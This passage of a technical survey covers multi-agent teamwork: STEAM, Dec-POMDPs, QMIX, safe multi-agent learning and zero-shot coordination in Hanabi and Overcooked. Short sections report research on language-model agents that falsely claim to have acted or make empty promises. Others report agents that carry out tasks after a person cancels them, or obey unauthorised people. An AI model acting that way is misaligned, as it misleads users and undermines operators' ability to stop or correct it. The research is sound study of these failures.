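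The transport mission reused all 283 of STEAM's rules, which supports the claim that the rules are general. Simulated soccer reused only 110 of them. In the RoboCup competitions, teams of 11 programs play on a simulated field, and each player sees only part of it. Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts*, report that their 1997 team came third and their 1998 team fourth, among 30 to 35 entrants. They also played both teams against two 1997 rivals, with STEAM's messages switched on and off:

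| Team | Opponent | Average goal difference with messages | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS97 | Andhill97 | −3.38 | −4.36 |
| ISIS97 | CMUnited97 | +3.27 | +1.73 |
| ISIS98 | Andhill97 | −1.53 | −2.13 |
| ISIS98 | CMUnited97 | +4.04 | +3.91 |

The messages made a statistically significant difference only for ISIS97, whose players had a poor sense of where they and the ball were. One defender usually stayed near the goal, could tell from there when the ball was far away, and had a duty to tell the others. The ISIS98 players could work out these positions themselves, so they learned little from one another's messages. The duty to inform is therefore most valuable when teammates know different things, but that is also when it is hardest to guess what they need to know.

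These games tested only the messages. Marsella, Adibi and colleagues note in *Experiences acquired in the design of RoboCup teams* that the soccer teams did not use STEAM's method for replacing failed members.

### Three objections

Agents can't guarantee mutual belief if messages can get lost. Suppose the commander radios "attack at dawn". It can't be sure that the message arrived until a pilot confirms it, and the pilot can't be sure that the confirmation arrived until the commander confirms that, and so on. However many confirmations get through, the sender of the last one can't be sure that it arrived. Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. STEAM's leader repeats its message if nobody answers in time, but Tambe concedes that the general problem remains open.

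But teams may not need full mutual belief. Many programs require only that each agent believe that all its teammates believe something, and ignore the deeper levels. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) showed that agents can act jointly without common belief, another name for mutual belief. They argue that a weaker kind is necessary and sufficient, in which each agent needs the belief when it performs its own part, not at the same moment as everyone else. This relaxes the timing, but it doesn't help a pilot that never received the message.

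Another objection is that reasoning in such a logic takes too long, particularly when beliefs about beliefs can nest without limit. Tambe replies that the theories are specifications for designers, and that agents were never meant to prove theorems from them in flight. STEAM turns the theory into if-then rules, such as "if you learn that a shared step is over and the team doesn't know, consider telling it". Because the program uses these rules instead of the full logic, the logic's guarantees don't automatically apply to it.

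The most important objection for learned agents is that an agent can declare a commitment it doesn't hold. Levesque and colleagues accept this. Their theory defines joint commitment but gives no way to recognise one or detect deception. By their definition, if one party is lying, there is no joint commitment, whatever the other believes. They compare this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways to verify that the parties comply. STEAM's designers could inspect the rules that produced its commitments, but nobody can do this for a language model's promise, so the model's teammates have to check what it does.

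### Promises between language-model agents

A language model can also promise, in apparent good faith, something it cannot do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder the next morning. Many chatbots run only when the user writes to them, so they cannot keep a promise to remind someone tomorrow. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made empty promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9 per cent of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent.

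Telling the smaller models when they would run cut these failures nearly in half. When they did have a scheduling tool, this information made no difference, because they promised a reminder and then didn't call the tool. The experiments paired one model with one user, but the problem also affects teams. An agent that runs only when it receives a message can't fulfil a duty to inform that arises while it is idle, so the program around it has to monitor the goal and wake it up.

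In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents explicit commitments, drawing on joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM. In one of their Minecraft tasks, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, but only B knows which of them is supposed to build it. A proposes a part for each agent, for example that A will hand over planks and B will build and deliver the table. If the two parts fit together, a program records them as a commitment. A owes B the planks, and B owes the table only once the program has verified that the planks arrived.

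The commitments mainly saved time, because agents using free-form conversation already succeeded so often that there was hardly any room to improve reliability. With small models trained for the task, agents succeeded in all 128 test tasks with both methods, but the median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with the compact commitment format and 7.1 seconds with conversation. Most of the saving came from the compact notation, since the same content written out in a longer structured format took about as long as conversation. With a larger DeepSeek model, the agents succeeded in 768 of 768 trials using the compact format and 766 of 768 using conversation.

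In one test, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave the agents misleading feedback about who should build the table. The agents formed 403 commitments and kept every one, and the tables reached the right place. But the wrong agent did the building every time, which violated the original assignment. If the assignment had reflected who had permission to do the work, a check on whether the agents kept their commitments would have missed the violation. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) makes the related point that writing a goal down does not ensure that people and agents read it the same way.

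The experiments used two agents, reliable messages and a world that didn't change by itself, so they left out most of the conditions that made the helicopter teams fail. It remains unclear whether explicit commitments would help a larger team when a member breaks down or the goal becomes impossible halfway through.

### When a person calls off the goal

In the theory of joint intentions, a person's stop order can end the goal only through the reason *q*, because the order doesn't achieve the goal or make it impossible. Levesque and colleagues suggest using *q* to build in an expiry date, and a designer could also define it as "the operator still wants this". A stop order would then make the goal irrelevant. If *q* doesn't mention the operator, the team should carry on under the theory's definition.

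The 1990 definition of a weak goal covers private discoveries that *p* is achieved or impossible, but not that it is irrelevant. A member that alone hears the stop order would therefore have to keep pursuing the goal until the whole team knew about it. Tambe's version adds irrelevance, so the member can stop at once and must pass the order on. Even then, STEAM sends the message only if the penalty for not sending it is high enough. Designers would have to set that penalty very high for stop orders, and make sure that the repair routine doesn't treat a member that has obeyed one as failed and replace it.

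The team also needs to know who can cancel a commitment. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied this with a single assistant in a simulated workplace chat. The assistant promises one person that it will, for example, book a room once the agenda is final, and then someone tells it not to. Under their rule, only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, can cancel it. Seniority alone is not enough. A rule like this stops colleagues from interfering with a task, but it would also stop a safety officer from cancelling the task unless the policy gives that officer the right to do so.

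Without a stated policy, the six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69 per cent of runs after the right person had directly cancelled it, often after acknowledging the cancellation. Two stronger models almost never did this, but they dropped the task in 83 and 89 per cent of runs when an unauthorised colleague told them to. When the right person cancelled the task and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67 per cent of runs.

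A one-paragraph policy largely stopped the two stronger models from obeying unauthorised cancellations. It didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled tasks, and it raised the rate at which gpt-6-luna did so from 21 to 49 per cent of runs. Wei and colleagues found that four of five models stopped carrying out cancelled tasks when the assistant kept a written ledger of its promises and whether each still stood. With both the policy and the ledger, gpt-6-luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone.

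## Two agents and a hidden tiger: the cost of separate observations

STEAM's rule for sending messages relied on costs that its designers supplied by hand. A more exact approach is to write down the whole problem, including what each agent can observe, and calculate the best joint policy. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means that the agents may not see the state directly, and "decentralised" means that each acts on its own observations.

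A common test case is a puzzle from *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003). Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. At each step, each agent either opens a door or listens for the tiger. Neither agent can see or hear what the other does.

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define a Dec-POMDP by nine components:

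| Symbol | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of agents | 2 |
| *S* | Possible states | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| *A* | Joint actions, with one action per agent | Each agent opens left, opens right or listens |
| *T* | Probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door; otherwise it stays where it is |
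| *R* | One reward for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | From −101 to +20 |
| Ω | Joint observations, with one observation per agent | Each agent hears the tiger on the left or on the right |
| *O* | Probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the new state | If both listen, each independently hears the correct side with probability 0.85 |
| *h* | Horizon, the number of steps | Varies |
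| *b*⁰ | Probability of each starting state | 0.5 each |

A local policy π*ᵢ* gives agent *i*'s next action for every sequence of observations it might have received. The value of a joint policy π = (π₁, …, π*ₙ*) is the expected sum of the team's rewards over the *h* steps:

*V*(π) = E[*R*(*s*⁰, *a*⁰) + *R*(*s*¹, *a*¹) + … + *R*(*s*ʰ⁻¹, *a*ʰ⁻¹)]

Solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest value. One computer can do this in advance with the full model, but once the agents start, each knows only the joint policy and its own history. They don't observe the rewards, so an agent can't tell when the tiger has attacked it.

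### One step of the tiger problem

If both agents open the treasure door, the team gets 20. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100. Suppose both have listened once, and each now opens the door on the side where it did *not* hear the tiger:

| What they heard | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heard the correct side | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | +20 | +14.45 |
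| Both heard the wrong side | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | −50 | −1.13 |
| They heard different sides | 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255 | −100 | −25.50 |
| **Expected value** | | | **−12.2** |

Each agent is 85 per cent sure where the tiger is but only 74.5 per cent sure that its partner heard the same thing, and nearly all the losses come from disagreement between the agents.

Now suppose the agents can tell each other what they heard before acting. If they heard the tiger on the same side, they open the other door as before. If they disagree, they listen again, and the team's reward is −2 instead of −100. The contribution from disagreement shrinks from −25.50 to −0.51, and the expected value rises to about +12.8. The agents hear no more accurately than before, and they still open the tiger's door together just as often.

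Both figures leave out the first listen, which also loses 2 points. Including it, the team that compares notes expects 10.8 points over the two steps. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) reports that the best value over two steps without messages is −4, which the agents get by listening both times. Letting only one of them open a door doesn't help, because that earns 9 points if the door is right and loses 101 if it is wrong, an average of −7.5 at this level of accuracy. Comparing notes once therefore raises the team's expected total by 14.8 points, so the agents should do it if the penalty for communicating is smaller than that.

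With a third step, the team can expect a positive total reward without any messages. Each agent listens twice and opens a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times. Otherwise it listens again. Oliehoek and colleagues' program confirms that this policy's value, 5.19, is the best possible. The extra step makes the agents less likely to contradict each other.

### Why separate observations are so hard to plan for

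A single agent that can't see the state can summarise everything it has observed in a *belief*, a probability for each state. If one agent received both sets of sounds in the tiger problem, it would only have to remember how many more times it had heard the tiger on the left than on the right since the last door opened. Two separate agents don't have this shared summary. Each must also allow for everything its partner might have heard, because what the partner heard determines what it will do.

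The planner therefore has to choose an action for every history each agent might have. In the tiger problem, the number of possible histories doubles with each step, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. There are 729 joint policies for two steps, about 4.8 million for three, and about 4 × 10²⁹ for five.

In 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no method can avoid this kind of growth entirely. Deciding whether a joint policy can reach a given value over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Researchers have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXP-complete problems, whereas they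 only believe this about NP-hard problems. In the worst case, solving a NEXP-complete problem most likely takes doubly exponential time.

The proof uses a guessing game about tiling a huge square grid. The tiles come in several types, and rules limit which types may be next to each other. The environment picks two cells at random, and each agent observes the position of one. Each agent then names a tile type for its cell, and the team loses a point if the two answers break a rule. For example, the agents must name the same type if they were given the same cell, and compatible types if the cells are neighbours.

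Either agent could be asked about any cell, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire grid. If they could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit together. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the environment needs only 40 steps to specify both positions, but the agreed tiling has to cover more than a million cells. Deciding whether such a tiling exists was already known to be NEXP-complete.

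The problem is just as hard when the agents' observations together determine the state completely, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing information. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding a third agent that sees the whole state but has no influence on anything and can't pass on what it sees. A later version of the paper, written with Robert Givan, extends this result to two agents.

### Easier cases, and what communication changes

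*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) identifies which assumptions make the problem easier. Its main example is two Mars rovers that have to meet. In the table below, P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with polynomial memory but probably need more than polynomial time.

| Situation | Complexity over a finite horizon |
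|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent that sees only part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete |
| Several agents with free communication that reveals the whole state | P-complete |
| Agents that don't affect one another's movements or observations, and whose combined observations reveal the state | NP-complete |
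| The same, with one shared goal state, equal action costs and no communication | P-complete |

The last two rows describe loosely coupled agents. If neither rover can interfere with the other, each needs to remember only its location and the time, not its whole history. If there is also just one possible meeting point, each can plan its own quickest route there. This matches the finding about the transport agencies that coupling matters more than the number of agents.

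Free communication helps so much in the fourth row because it turns the team into a single agent with many sensors. In the tiger problem, sharing every sound still wouldn't reveal for certain where the tiger is, so the agents would be like the single agent in the second row. If sending messages reduces the team's reward, the general problem remains NEXP-complete. The penalty might be so large that the best policy is to send no messages, and the planner has to consider that case.

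Goldman and Zilberstein also proved that if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, exchanging raw observations is at least as good as using any other language, including one with instructions or commitments like STEAM's. But this holds only if the agents can calculate the best policy. Goldman and Zilberstein suggest that other kinds of message may still be useful as approximations that are easier to compute.

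More recent work deals with teams that can share some of what they know. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) divides each agent's knowledge into common information, which everyone has, and private information. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) uses the same division to plan when shops should share data. Its policies suggest simple rules, such as sharing after a large jump in demand and not sharing when stocks are plentiful and uncertainty is low. The method finds near-optimal policies only for a few shops with small inventories.

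*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) presents another approach, in which agents with different information calculate the team's next actions separately and are guaranteed to arrive at the same ones. The method also estimates how much the team is likely to lose by not sharing more information, which an agent can use to decide whether to send a message. The tests used a simulated fire-detection task, and the agents committed to a sequence of actions in advance instead of reacting to each new observation.

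### What the hardness result means in practice

Some problems are easier than the worst case. Oliehoek and colleagues' program finds exact solutions by merging histories that lead to the same predictions. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent learns the same from hearing "left, right" as from hearing "right, left". Before the last of five steps, there are 256 combinations of the two agents' histories, and merging reduces them to about 40 on average. The program solved the tiger problem for up to six steps and a problem about robots collecting rubbish for up to 70. It solved a problem about sharing a radio channel for 900 steps, because the observations reveal only which actions the agents took. But it solved a problem in which two robots push boxes together for only four steps.

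Finding a policy within a fixed distance of the best is also NEXP-complete, so a fast method can't guarantee a small error on every problem (assuming, as most researchers do, that NEXP-complete problems need more than exponential time). In 2013, the best approximate method that Oliehoek and colleagues compared with their own scored 53 on three steps of the box-pushing problem, where the optimum is 66.

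One can still check afterwards how good a policy is for a particular problem. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, search for policies that depend only on the last few observations. They also calculate an upper bound on the best possible value by assuming that the agents learn the true state every so often, which can only help them. On box pushing with up to 100 steps, their policies came within 1 per cent of this bound, and therefore of the optimum.

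Large teams are also manageable if many of the agents are interchangeable. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) count how many agents follow each policy instead of tracking which agent follows which, and this keeps certain problems tractable as the team grows.

The main consequence for safety is that a designer can't assume that a capable planner has found the best joint policy, or that the best one is good. In the two-step tiger problem, even a perfect planner can't do better than −4 without messages, because more computing power doesn't give an agent the observations it lacks.

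### Training together, acting apart

All these methods need an accurate model of the problem. Without one, the agents have to use reinforcement learning, and agents that learn separately disrupt one another's learning. The usual remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, often in a simulator, the training program can use the full state and everything the agents observe and do. Afterwards, each agent has to act only on its own observations.

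The best-known method of this kind is QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It relies on *value decomposition*, which splits an estimate of the team's future reward into one part per agent:

1. Each agent has a neural network that takes its own history and estimates a value *Qᵢ* for each action it could take next.
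2. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into *Q*ₜₒₜ, an estimate of the team's total future reward. Other networks, which see the full state, set the mixing network's weights, and these weights can never be negative.
3. After each step, the program compares *Q*ₜₒₜ with a target, *y* = *r* + γ · max *Q*ₜₒₜ(next step). Here *r* is the reward the team just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then adjusts all the networks to reduce (*Q*ₜₒₜ − *y*)².
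4. When training is over, the mixing network is no longer needed. Each agent takes the action with its own highest *Qᵢ*.

Because the weights are never negative, raising an agent's own value can't lower the team's estimated value:

∂*Q*ₜₒₜ / ∂*Qᵢ* ≥ 0 for every agent *i*

So if every agent picks its own best action, the result is also the best joint action according to *Q*ₜₒₜ. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but QMIX compares only 100 individual values. An earlier method, value decomposition networks, adds up the *Qᵢ*. That also satisfies the condition, but it can represent far fewer problems and ignores the full state.

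Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. QMIX learned faster and performed better than methods that trained the agents separately, added up their value estimates, or used a central evaluator to train them. Its advantage was largest in the harder battles and in those with several types of unit.

### When the decomposition fails

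The condition on the weights has a price. In any given state, QMIX has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever its partner does, and this is wrong for many cooperative tasks. Suppose two robots can each lift a crate, wait or recharge:

| | Partner lifts | Partner waits | Partner recharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | +10 | −20 | −20 |
| **Wait** | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Recharge** | −20 | 0 | 0 |

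Lifting is the best action if the partner lifts too, and the worst if it doesn't. QMIX can't represent this, so it learns the closest fit it can. If the robots try all nine combinations equally often, ranking lifting first gives a total squared error of at least 800, while ranking it last gives 720, the lowest possible. QMIX would therefore learn never to lift, and the team would earn 0 instead of 10. If the robots already lifted together most of the time, the closest fit would rank lifting first. Rashid and colleagues cite a similar result by Mahajan and colleagues, who showed that QMIX can miss the best policy and that more random exploration makes this worse.

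The tiger problem has the same feature. Opening the tiger's door is normally a terrible choice, but if the partner is about to open it, opening it too reduces the loss from 100 to 50. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some problems have no accurate decomposition of this kind. QTRAN, another method, removes most of the restriction, but Rashid and colleagues report that it is hard to train and did poorly in StarCraft.

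Central training also can't give the agents information they will lack when they act. A simulator could show both agents where the tiger is throughout training, but afterwards, without messages, they would still earn at most 5.19 over three steps. Agents that have only trained with each other may also rely on private conventions that fail with an unfamiliar partner.

### Safety constraints

A shared reward doesn't by itself stop a team from doing damage on the way to its goal. In *constrained* multi-agent reinforcement learning, the designer states the limit separately. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) defines the problem by adding two things to the usual model: a cost *c*, which depends on the state and the joint action, and a budget *d* for the total cost of each episode, meaning one run of the task. A typical version of the aim is:

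maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

Many methods enforce such limits with a Lagrange multiplier λ, as *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the simplest form, the program trains the agents on *r* − λ*c*, raising λ while the team is over budget and lowering it when the team is under budget.

Such a limit applies to an average. If it allows one collision per episode, a team that has ten collisions in every tenth episode and none in the others satisfies it. The agents may also exceed the limit many times before they learn to stay within it, which matters if they train on real machines.

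Central training also does not fully solve the problem of the purchasing agents with a shared limit. The program can penalise overspending during training, but afterwards the agents still need messages or fixed shares of the limit to be certain of staying within it.

*Co2PO* (2026) addresses this kind of failure. It argues that agents with the same reward often violate constraints because of poor timing or because they don't know what the others are doing. The agents still choose their own actions, but they receive coordination signals when their interactions are riskiest. On cooperative safety benchmarks, the trained policies stayed within the cost limit, though this doesn't guarantee the same result in a new setting.

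Some methods do offer guarantees, by taking safety-critical decisions away from the learned policy. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides control into two levels. The upper level learns how to coordinate, while a low-level controller restricts the agents to movements that satisfy the constraints. The paper proves that this keeps the agents safe under mild assumptions. In its experiments, safety rates were nearly perfect, even with different numbers of agents and obstacles. The remaining failures may have occurred in runs where the assumptions didn't hold.

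Shields can also come with proofs, but checking each agent separately may rule out the best safe joint action. Suppose two robots reach a crossing where it is safe for either one to go, but not both. Separate shields have to stop both robots, because neither shield can assume the other robot will wait. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves this by giving each agent a contract, such as "wait while the other robot crosses". Each agent's shield enforces that agent's contract and assumes the other agents keep theirs. The proof of the team's safety therefore depends on every agent having a working shield, and on the contracts covering everything the designer wants to prevent.

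## Hanabi and Overcooked: learned partners that fail with strangers

Methods such as QMIX train a team together and assume that the same team will later act together. But a household robot or a self-driving car will also encounter people and machines that were not part of its training. Even if they share the agent's goal, they can fail to coordinate with it, because a shared goal doesn't settle which of several equally good methods to use.

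### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 point if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so the players can only pick at random, and they earn 0.1 points on average.

Now suppose one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. It is the only lever that differs, so two strangers who think this through will both pick it and get 0.9. If they instead choose at random among the levers that give 1, they match only one time in nine and get 0.11 on average.

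When an agent practises with a copy of itself, the pair soon settles on one of the levers worth 1. Neither then has any reason to try another, so the agent won't learn to pick the 0.9 lever. A second pair that trains separately does the same, but probably with a different lever. Each pair has formed a convention that works perfectly until someone swaps the partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) compares conventions to languages, since two agents can work together in English or French if both use the same one.

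### Self-play and cross-play

*Self-play* means training an agent with copies of itself, or training a fixed team together. The self-play score is what the team earns with the partners it trained with. *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. For two separately trained pairs, π and ρ, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

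XP(π, ρ) = ½ · [*V*(π₁, ρ₂) + *V*(ρ₁, π₂)]

Here *V* is the expected team reward, as in the tiger problem, and each pair supplies the first player once. In the second lever game, agents trained by self-play score 1 with their own partners and about 0.11 in cross-play. A gap this large means the agents depend on arbitrary conventions from training.

*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of building agents that do well in cross-play without practicing together first. Their designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on anything specific to the game. *Ad hoc teamwork* is a broader problem, which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues describe in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010) as collaboration without pre-coordination. The agent must be ready for many types of teammate, as when a robot joins an existing soccer team. Its teammates may not have been designed to work with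 strangers, but it can usually learn about them while working with them.

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where this problem hardly arises. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a two-player competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does at least as well if the opponent makes a mistake, but in a cooperative game, an agent that counts on a perfect partner does worse when the partner does something else. In their example, the agent chooses a move that would earn 8 with the expected reply, but gets 1 because its partner replies differently.

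### Hanabi before and after Other-Play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it lays down in the right order, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. A hint uses one of eight tokens, a discard recovers one, and the third misplayed card ends the game.

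Because hints are scarce, players give them extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention learned agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention that a stranger would not guess.

In 2019, the best learning method for Hanabi was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four versions of it, varying the neural network and the random starting point, and then paired the agents within each version:

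| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and don't predict the differences in cross-play. In one pairing, a SAD agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its SAD partner understood it as "play your second card".

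*Other-Play* removes many of these conventions by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the second lever game, one can swap any of the nine levers that pay 1, but not the one that pays 0.9. In Hanabi, one can rearrange the five colours in 120 ways. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest *V*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

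E[*V*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a symmetry chosen at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own random relabelling in every game. A card that one agent sees as blue may look red to its partner. A rule like "a blue hint means play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see that hint as any of the five colours. Hints about numbers still work, since the relabelling doesn't affect them. Hu and colleagues also proved that if the agents have no labels to go by and one of them uses Other-Play, its partner can't do better than to use it too.

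Other-Play can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. Hu and colleagues' best agent trained with SAD and Other-Play tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card. Another agent from the same group used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes more generally that Other-Play can help only as far as the game has symmetries. The extra prediction task, in which agents guess whether each of their own cards is playable, raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they could infer about the cards.

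They also had 20 members of a board-game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45 and 85 per cent of games respectively. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents from other runs that differed only in their random starting point, unlike the agents that scored 2.52. Even a good cross-play score therefore didn't mean that it could play with people.

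Larger teams made the problem worse. In the three-player tests in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with bots that imitated people. In the basic form of off-belief learning, each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. Later rounds of training add further meanings, and the agents did better than Other-Play agents when paired with the imitation bots.

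People also find it difficult to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi experts with more than 500 hours of play did worse overall than two AI agents when paired with a range of unfamiliar players. The experts did clearly better than the agents only when paired with other experts, though each group had few games.

### Overcooked with human partners

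Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for 20 points. They have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other in a small kitchen.

The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens and trained simple models to imitate them. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained with a small population of other agents, and agents trained first by self-play and then with one of these models.

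Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of its rivals in the other two. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

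In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agent usually played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. In another kitchen with two pots, it used only the top pot and stood waiting for the person to serve the soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The agents' performance differed less with people than with simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them.

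Some of these failures may have come from inexperience rather than clashing conventions. An agent that has only practised with itself has never seen many of the situations a person creates, such as an onion left in an odd place. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added such situations to training and found that their absence largely explained the failures in the original game. They concluded that the original game was a poor test of zero-shot coordination and built a new version in which wide experience is not enough. Some of its kitchens require players to form a convention during the game.

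### Training with more partners or in more kitchens

The usual way to prepare an agent for strangers is to train it with many partners. In fictitious co-play, for example, an agent trains with a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of training. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchens instead. Its agents trained only with themselves, but in kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. Carroll and colleagues had proposed a similar experiment in 2019.

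Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the original kitchens, 40 in each. The agents with varied training had not trained in either kitchen, but they did significantly better with people than fictitious co-play agents that had. The agents with varied training scored lower than agents trained in those kitchens with E3T, a method that makes one partner act partly at random. In 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero even with AI partners.

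Since the study used the original Overcooked, much of the benefit may have come from seeing more situations. But Jha and colleagues also tested a simple game in which two players must go to different squares, so they need to agree on who goes where. With unfamiliar partners, agents trained on many versions of that game scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 that a player who always adapted correctly would score. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied kitchens.

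### Human conventions and stand-ins for people

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi bots on a large set of human games to stand in for human players (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*). They host the bots themselves and have released only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes the H-Group, a community of serious Hanabi players that publishes and teaches a whole system of conventions. *The Convention Gap* (2026) measures how much players gain from meanings beyond the literal hints. It calculates how often their plays would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning, and subtracts how often they actually fail. If the expected rate were 40 per cent and the actual rate 10 per cent, the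 gap would be 30 percentage points.

### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on text about many human conventions, which might help them cooperate with strangers. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models play Hanabi by choosing each move themselves. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. When one Grok 3 Mini agent joined a team of weaker o4-mini agents, the score was between what the two models achieved separately, rather than collapsing as the SAD agents' score did. The models were from 2025, and the mixed-team test covered only one pair.

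Language models can fail to coordinate even in a simpler game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to signal which it is to the other player. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to show the other the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. With a stranger who is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 points on average, so showing the animal is better. But Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, GPT-5.2 interpreted it as the dog, and each model's reasoning described its choice as the usual or natural one. Some programs written by language models relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

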